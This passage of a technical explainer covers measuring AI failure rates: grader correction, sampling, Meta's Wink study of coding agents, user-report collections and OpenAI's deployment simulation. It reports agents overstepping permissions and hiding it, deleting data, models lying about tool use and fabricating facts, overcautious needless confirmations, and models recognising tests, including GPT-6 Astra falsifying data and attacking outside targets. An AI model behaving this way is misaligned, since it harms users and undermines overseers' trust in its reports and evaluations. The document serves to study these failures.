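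In 2025 OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If one response in a hundred was about politics, 0.01% of all responses could be as many as 1% of the political ones.

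## Measuring how often failures occur in live use

A failure rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of, as the figures for political bias show. To measure how often a deployed system fails, a developer first chooses a unit to count, then samples production traffic, labels the sample with a grader, corrects for the grader's mistakes and states how uncertain the result is. These steps require a system already in use. The next section describes other methods for predicting the failure rates of unreleased models.

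### Messages, conversations, users or tasks

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress and gives each estimate in two units.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
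| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figures are three to seven times higher than the message figures because one such message is enough for a user to be counted. The size of the gap depends on how concentrated these messages are among users. Suppose everyone sent 50 messages a week. If the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania were spread randomly across users, about 0.5% of users would send at least one. If only 0.07% of users sent them, they would send about seven each.

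The definition of the suicide category also changes between the columns. The user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users fall into more than one category, so the rows can't be added to get a total.

These rates measure distress among users, not failures by the model. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of inadequate responses by 65% to 80% in these three areas, but the post doesn't give the rate itself. The error rates on OpenAI's tests can't substitute for it, because these tests, like the GPT-5.5 set described earlier, consist of deliberately hard cases.

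For an agent, the natural unit to label is usually a whole task. The grader may also need to read more than the unit it labels. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) found this with an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one test, the customer asks the price of a coffee, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says to confirm the order. A grader that reads only the last reply can't tell whether the agent confirmed the right thing, because that depends on what the agent proposed three messages earlier.

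On sites where many people see the same item, the number of views matters too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, divides views of prohibited content by all views. If 1% of images break a rule but receive only 0.05% of views, the rate by this method is 0.05%. The share of users who saw at least one such image would be a third figure.

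### Sampling error

In a simple random sample, every unit of traffic has the same chance of selection. If a share p of n sampled units are failures, the 95% margin of error is about

**± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)**

With 5% failures in 10,000 conversations, the margin is 0.4 percentage points.

The formula assumes that the units are independent, but conversations from the same user may not be. One remedy is to treat each user's conversations as a block, draw a sample of blocks at random with replacement, and recalculate the rate, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of machine-written peer reviews, resamples whole scientific papers in this way because several comparisons come from each one.

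A larger sample reduces this margin but does nothing about a grader that makes systematic mistakes.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are failures. A grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good outputs. It therefore flags 900 real failures and 999 good outputs, a total of 1,899, so the measured failure rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. More than half of the flagged outputs are good.

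Dobi and colleagues work through the same case and conclude that false alarms matter much more than missed failures when failures are rare. Missing 10% of failures can lower the measured rate by only a tenth, but wrongly flagging even a tiny share of good outputs can produce more false alarms than there are failures. OpenAI compares its own problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It reports signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, and a system that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 could produce that whole figure. OpenAI's post gives neither the system's error rates nor a margin of error, so its figures are best read as rough indications of scale.

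If the grader's error rates are known, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening recovers the true rate:

**true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

The catch rate is the share of failures that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. In the example, the failure rate is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%. This rearranges the formula from the jailbreak section.

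In practice, people have to estimate the grader's error rates by labelling some outputs by hand, and rare failures require many labels. Suppose they check 10,000 good outputs and find that the grader flagged 10. The 95% range for the false-alarm rate is then about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 0.16% down to 0.01%.

With too few labels, the formula can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies it to film recommendations using only three human-labelled examples of one of the two classes. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Some researchers replace a negative result with zero, but that zero doesn't mean there were no failures.

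One way around the problem is to correct the rate within a group where the event is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for police crash reports that involve harm to pregnant women, which are about one in a thousand. It first filters for likely reports, 78% of which are real cases according to a human check, and applies the formula only to those. This keeps false alarms in the other reports from swamping the count, but someone still has to check how many cases the filter missed.

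*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty from both the sample of traffic and the human labels used to measure the grader's accuracy. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width may be adequate for a failure that occurs in a third of outputs, but it is useless for one that occurs once in a thousand.

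### A grader that flags nothing

No formula can correct the failure rate measured by a grader that never flags anything. When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. In the study of the ordering agent, the automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects.

The grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the pass-or-fail check didn't use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A program generated the customers' side of these conversations and produced more difficult situations than usual, so the number of defects isn't a rate for real customers. But the results do show that a developer should test a grader on known failures before believing a low failure rate.

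People miss failures too. When two people independently labelled 80 of the agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those one person had missed a defect. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. A correction based on human labels can only recover the rate those people would have reported.

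### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the grader's two error rates and measures its average mistake directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to combine a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. The grader labels a large random sample, and people label a small one that the grader has also labelled. Then

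**estimated rate = grader's rate on the large sample − (grader's rate − human rate) on the small sample**

Suppose a grader flags 12% of 100,000 conversations. People label another 1,000 and find 95 failures (9.5%). The grader catches 85 of these, misses 10 and wrongly flags 40 good conversations, so it flags 125 (12.5%). Its rate on this sample is 3 points too high, so the estimated failure rate for the 100,000 conversations is 12% − 3% = 9%.

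The human labels alone would give 9.5%, with a margin of 1.8 points. Adding the grader's labels reduces the margin to 1.4 points, about what 1,700 human labels alone would achieve. The method works even if the grader is biased, as long as people label a random sample of the same traffic, but a poor grader makes the estimate less precise. A refined version gives the grader's labels less weight when they are unreliable, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with a suitable weight, it does at least as well as human labels alone.

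Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The grader in the film study made 8 false alarms and 16 misses in its human-labelled sample, but its rate was only 4 points too low. A grader can be accurate enough to measure a rate and still be unreliable about individual cases. The human labellers also saw the grader's verdict while labelling, which may have drawn them toward it and made the grader look more accurate. Hiding the verdict would avoid this.

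Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen because it can still work when the human labels come from different traffic.

For example, suppose a grader always catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. In a month when 10% of outputs are failures, it flags 12.5%, which is 2.5 points too high. The next month, 30% are failures and it flags 27.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. Subtracting the first month's 2.5-point error from the second month's figure would give 25%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 30%.

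This advantage disappears if the grader's error rates also change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that graders were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. Applying the same error rates to both models made the less accurate one appear to be ahead with high confidence. To rank deployed models, people should therefore label some outputs from each model. When fresh labels from the same traffic are available, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

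### When a sample contains no failures

If each output has a chance p of being a failure, a random sample of n outputs contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

**95% upper limit = 3/n**

By the *rule of three*, if 3,000 random conversations contain no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. The rule is a good approximation for samples larger than about 30.

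The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If no failures occur, the limit is 1% for a sample of 300 and 0.1% for a sample of 3,000, purely because of the difference in sample size. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the confusion this causes in drug safety, where the rule can make a side effect that nobody observed in trials look more common than it is.

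The grader must also be able to recognise the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If a grader catches only 20% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 15/n rather than 3/n, so 3,000 conversations with no flags are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.5%.

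AI developers don't always publish enough information to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% doesn't show there were no failures unless the developer also gives the sample size and how it rounded the figure. Zero failures in ten trials and four in a thousand could both appear as 0%. Also, repeated attempts at a single task aren't a random sample of tasks.

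### Looking harder where failures are likely

When failures are rare, a simple random sample wastes most of its labels on outputs that didn't fail. *Stratified sampling* divides the traffic into groups, takes a random sample from each and weights the results by each group's share of the traffic.

Suppose a cheap automatic score marks 20,000 of a million conversations as suspicious. A team labels 1,000 conversations from each group.

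| Group | Conversations | Labelled | Failures found | Conversations each label represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 20,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Other | 980,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 980 | 1,960 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 152 | | 4,960 |

The estimated rate is 0.5%. Without the weights, the team would have reported 152 failures in 2,000 conversations, or 7.6%.

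The two failures in the ordinary group account for 40% of the estimate. If the team had found four, the rate would have been 0.7%. So the team should probably move some of its labels to the ordinary conversations, even though most of those conversations will contain no failures. If it skipped that group, it would miss every failure that can't be detected from the automatic score.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses such weights in a study of security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions that people can add to an agent. One website supplied 64.4% of the skills but only half the sample, so each of its sampled skills counts as 0.644/0.5 = 1.29, and each one from the other site counts as 0.71. The study estimates that 26.1% of skills have a flaw if uncertain cases don't count, and 29.9% if they all do.

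*Importance sampling* gives each item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into a few groups. An item with ten times the usual chance counts for a tenth as much. Pinterest bases the chance on an item's views and a risk score, and adds a small amount so that no item's chance is zero. Over a year of daily use, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations in samples of the same size.

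Sampling risky items too heavily can make the estimate less precise, because a violation with a low risk score gets a very large weight if it is sampled. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score in the ordinary way made the 95% range 46% narrower than using views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power made the range almost three times wider than the ordinary method did.

Stratified sampling also helps with the human labels. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) found that applying prediction-powered inference within groups can make estimates considerably more precise.

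### Wink: misbehaviour in coding agents

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents misbehave in everyday use by developers at Meta. Its unit of analysis is the *trajectory*, a record of the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the results.

The researchers first read hundreds of trajectories that users had marked with a "dislike" and sorted the problems into types. They then built a language-model grader for each type and required that at least 80% of the trajectories it flagged have the problem. The graders ran on 10% of daily traffic, about 8,000 trajectories. For a baseline, the researchers took a separate random sample of about 42,800 trajectories from five weeks of use.

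| Misbehaviour | Trajectories flagged | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 6,827 | 15.95% |
| Repeatedly failed to use tools correctly | 6,001 | 14.02% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 2,833 | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 2,232 | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | 12,499 | 29.2% |

The sampling error on the overall rate is only about 0.4 points, but the graders' error could be much larger. If exactly 80% of flagged trajectories were real cases, they would make up 23.4% of the sample. The true rate also depends on how many real cases the graders missed, which Nanda and colleagues don't report. If the graders caught 70% of them, the true rate would be 23.4% / 0.7 = 33%. The graders may also fall short of the 80% standard in ordinary traffic, since a grader's flags are more often wrong where the problem is less common. The 29% figure is therefore good evidence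 that these problems are common at Meta, but it isn't precise, and other companies' agents may differ.

Wink also shows that the failure rate depends on the unit counted. In a later experiment, 5.3% of tool calls failed, and 14% of trajectories had repeated tool problems. The definitions differ somewhat, but a trajectory also has more chances to fail than a single call, just as a response has more chances than a single claim in the hallucination figures.

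The sample contains 17,893 labels on 12,499 flagged trajectories, or 1.43 each, so different kinds of misbehaviour often appear together. If the four types were independent, about 36% of trajectories would have at least one, but only 29% do. Hard or long tasks may produce several problems, or one problem may lead to another. The definitions also overlap, so an agent that edits too many files may be labelled both for ignoring instructions and for making unrequested changes.

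Which of the two models failed more often depended on the type of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored instructions more often than Claude Opus 4.5 (18.7% of trajectories against 13.2%), but Opus got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%). Developers may have given the two models different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference.

### Collections of user reports

Members of the public can collect complaints about AI systems, even though they can't sample a company's traffic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled each report, and according to the site, the reported events have not been verified.

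| Label | Share of reports | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness (overriding limits to finish a task) | 43.4% | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily) | 9.1% | 328 |
| Unauthorized access | 6.6% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |

The remaining labels each apply to less than 3% of reports. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

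**reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that people report**

The collection provides only the number of reported failures. If twice as many people start using agents, reports may double without any change in the failure rate. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than a clumsy paragraph, although the site's grader rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of the reports. Drug regulators have the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects, and they advise against using them to calculate how often side effects occur. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of prohibited content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

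The collection's name may also mislead readers. Reward hacking usually means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, and only 217 reports have that label. The accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes the collection as over three thousand examples of reward hacking, but it uses a broader definition that includes overeagerness.

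Reports are still useful for finding rare disasters that a random sample would miss and failures that nobody thought to test for. Meta's categories for Wink began with complaints, and the researchers then used random samples to measure how common each category was.

### What several labels can reveal

Because one report can have several labels, a collection can also show which failures occur together. The published labels in Reward Hacking in the Wild add up to 4,902 across 3,607 reports, or 1.36 per report. If destructive actions and overeagerness were unrelated, about 622 × 1,566 / 3,607 = 270 reports would have both labels. A much higher count would show that the two tend to be reported together. To check this, researchers need the number of reports with each pair of labels as well as the totals.

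A smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, scores 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permissions and tried to conceal something. The two may be linked, since an agent that exceeds its permissions has something to hide. But the catalogue includes only documented incidents, and cases with both features may attract more attention, so the overlap could be smaller in ordinary use.

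Like the patterns in DeployBench, these labels describe outcomes rather than causes. To study how often causes occur together, a grader would also have to label features of the input, such as a missing fact or a contradictory instruction, in both successful and failed tasks. A feature that appears in half of all failures may be harmless if it also appears in half of all successes.

### Rerunning a failure without the suspected cause

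A cause that is more common among failures may not have produced a particular failure. Suppose the tenant from the first section sends a misspelt message that omits the date of the eviction notice, and the chatbot gives the wrong deadline. A developer can test both suspected causes with the four-version design described earlier, running each version 50 times.

| Version | Wrong answers in 50 runs |
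|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30 |
| Spelling corrected | 28 |
| Date added | 6 |
| Spelling corrected and date added | 5 |

In this invented case, adding the date prevents most of the errors and correcting the spelling makes little difference, so the missing date was the main cause.

Testing the unchanged version as well is essential because models often give different answers to the same input. If a chatbot fails on a message only one time in ten, a rerun will probably succeed whatever the developer changes. Almost any edit would then seem to fix the problem if the developer compared a single edited run with the original failure.

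When causes interact, it can be impossible to assign each one a separate share of the errors. If correcting either the spelling or the date had reduced the errors from 30 to 5, each correction would appear to prevent 83% of them. These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the errors require both causes. Removing either cause alone may also change nothing, as with the two false documents mentioned earlier.

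Agents are harder to rerun. The developer has to restore the files, tools and earlier messages as they were, and work in a copy so that the agent can't repeat real damage, such as deleting a database. After the edit, the agent may give a different reply, so the user's recorded next message may no longer make sense. Starting the rerun just before the failure reduces this problem, but the developer then can't test a cause that acted much earlier.

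A randomised experiment can measure the effect of a fix across live traffic. Meta built a system that monitors AI agents for misbehaviour and sends them corrective instructions, then turned the instructions on for a random subset of trajectories. The system detected misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks with the instructions on and 18.6% with them off. Random assignment makes it likely that the instructions caused the difference, but the experiment doesn't show why any particular agent misbehaved.

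Some explanations concern training rather than the input. The essay on reward hacking attributes both careless and overeager behaviour to the way developers reward models during training. Rerunning a prompt can't test this explanation, because the model stays the same. Researchers would need to train a second version of the model with different rewards and compare the two on the same tasks.

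## Forecasting failure rates before release

A developer can estimate a model's failure rates before anyone has used it by giving it conversations that people had with the previous model and counting the failures in its replies. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it to forecast failure rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the forecasts with ChatGPT traffic after each release.

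### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and cut each conversation off just after the sampled message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking, and write a grader for any that matter.
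4. Run the graders on all the replies. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast for that failure. Freeze it.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the two rates.

In the formula for the deployment failure rate, the old conversations supply P(c), the mix of causes, and the new model's replies show how often it fails on that mix. Nobody has to list the causes or know which ones interact. The method tests only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how people would react to the new model over several turns. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

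The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the three models before it. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to that part of the traffic.

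GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search or claiming to work on a task in the background. Because it grades both the simulated and the real replies, a forecast can match the measured rate even if both are wrong, for example if the grader misses half of all failures both before and after release.

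### Three hypotheses

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 publicly, along with three hypotheses:

- the simulation predicts failure rates better than the assumption that the previous model's rates will continue;
- it predicts them better than OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts;
- no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

The difficult prompts, like the OpenAI test sets described earlier, are real requests on which earlier models had failed. The researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and production failure rates of three earlier models, then used it to forecast a new model's failure rate in ordinary traffic from its score on the difficult prompts. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast. For example, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, and the line gave a forecast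 of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 11.4.

The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later found two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them made the simulation look less impressive.

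### How well the forecasts did

Before a release, a developer may mainly want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. The comparison between the simulation and difficult prompts covers nine kinds of prohibited content over three releases. When the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

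Those percentages are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremist content. No model failed on any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the test gave no prediction. On the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

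The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
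| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior 21-fold. It also forecast that the rate would fall below GPT-5.2's, but the rate tripled.

The typical forecast across the three models was much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Forecasts and measured rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but that figure makes the method look more accurate than it is. Some failures are far more common than others in every model, so even a crude forecast would correlate well with the measured rates.

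The first hypothesis failed because the simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of the previous model's rates (p = 0.66), although the simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 categories. The score measures how improbable the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were right. It gives most weight to common failures, so a few categories decided the result. Excluding the fabricated facts category would have put the simulation ahead on average, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

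Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had smaller errors than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It had smaller errors in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less. The result for large changes is encouraging, since those matter most, but the comparison somewhat favors the simulation because a forecast of no change is necessarily off by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11 categories. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

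On the second hypothesis, the simulation's estimates scored better than those from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, and the average difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the results. The difference wasn't significant when they used the forecasts registered before release (p = 0.13).

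The search of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. That conclusion assumes the search detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The main evidence for this assumption is a single case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers' automated search found it when they later simulated that release.

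### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. After release, a developer can separate the two by running the simulation again on the new model's own conversations:

**forecast ÷ actual rate = (simulated rate on old conversations ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ actual rate)**

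The first ratio shows the effect of the change in conversations, because both runs use the same model and simulation. The second shows the effect of the simulation, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same.

Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the second simulation gives 20 and the actual rate is 60. The change in conversations made the forecast half the second simulation's rate, and simulation error made that rate a third of the actual one. Together, the two errors made the forecast one sixth of the actual rate. Errors can also cancel. If the forecast were twice the second simulation's rate, and that rate were half the actual one, the forecast would equal the actual rate despite both errors.

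For GPT-5.4, the largest forecasting errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search today returns different pages than it did last month.

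Conversations also change while the model stays the same. Failure rates typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI's product updates may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

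### What the comparison leaves open

The study compares a random sample of real conversations with a set of difficult prompts, also from real conversations, chosen because earlier models had failed on them. The random sample gave better results, which supports the earlier point that natural inputs need not be representative. The study doesn't test constructed inputs, such as the HANS sentences or the résumés with swapped names, so it doesn't show how well a single-cause test would have predicted the same rates.

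The simulation also estimates how often a failure will happen without identifying its cause. It correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it did not show whether GPT-5.4 lied more when a search returned nothing, when the user pressed for an answer, or when both happened. To find out, a developer would have to edit and rerun the conversations in which the model lied.

### Models that recognise a test

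A test can give the wrong failure rate if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

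The traditional tests included software repair, competition mathematics and tests for scheming. They were easy to recognise as tests mainly because of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The few production conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works, so the researchers also had graders read GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

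| What the reasoning contained | Production conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about how its work would be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| An explicit statement that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. The two rows of the table count only awareness that the model put into words.

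A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects somebody to check, or carelessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the first concern. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo therefore concludes that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

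The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. The institute worried that this result might overstate the danger, because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it may attack only targets that it correctly believes are fake.

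When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs. Both versions used the same kind of simulation, so evaluation awareness alone probably doesn't explain the difference, although it may have affected both rates. Evaluation awareness is less likely to distort a comparison between matched versions than to distort a single rate, unless the change between versions also makes the test easier or harder to recognise.

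### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are the hardest case for deployment simulation, as they are for rerunning a failure. One task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model can't safely make them on real files and services. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They made these responses more realistic by giving that model:

- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call could get the identical result;
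- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- access to online services that let it read but not change anything.

A test of the method used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents. A language model compared the real and simulated endings of a task and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the tool simulator had no extra help, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help. Random guessing would give 50%. Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks also produced failure rates similar to the real ones.

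OpenAI later used the method for GPT-6 Astra, with 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 73 runs by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%) and 34 by Astra (0.063%), a drop of 53%. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge picked Astra's simulated ending as the real one in 42.6% of cases, and Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In the original work, which used several different models, the rate of such mentions was 0.76%. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The mentioned awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but the models may sometimes have been aware of a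 test without mentioning it. The same document reports that Astra's written reasoning is less informative than Sol's.

### Using old public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample production traffic, so Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production conversations.

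Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five models. They found that 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. This is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to predict whether the rate of a particular failure will double. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in production, although the behaviour is specific to newer models and does not appear in the original chats.

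The models' rankings on WildChat matched their rankings in production only moderately well. For each category, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their failure rates on WildChat and again by their failure rates in production. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, WildChat correctly identified the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

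Forecasts based on WildChat were much worse for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Their errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. The exact figure means little, because a ratio like this can become huge when one of the rates is close to zero, but the forecasts were also significantly worse on a second measure that allows for small counts. This is probably because WildChat contains few conversations of the relevant kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

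These six categories come from ChatGPT conversations, which involve far less agent work than OpenAI's coding product. WildChat may be even less informative about agents that work for hours on their own.

Outside researchers also lack access to a model's full chain of thought, which the graders use to judge deception. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because hidden doubts are hard to detect without the chain of thought.

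### WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll then compared WildChat, which consists mostly of short, everyday requests, with a test based on Petri. This Anthropic tool generates long artificial conversations designed to elicit serious misbehaviour from a model, such as deceiving its user, helping with misuse or undermining oversight.

The researchers took 10,000 WildChat conversations and had 15 models from four companies write new final replies. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. Ranking them by how often their replies were judged misaligned gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Petri score. The correlation between the rankings was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models came out in the same order.

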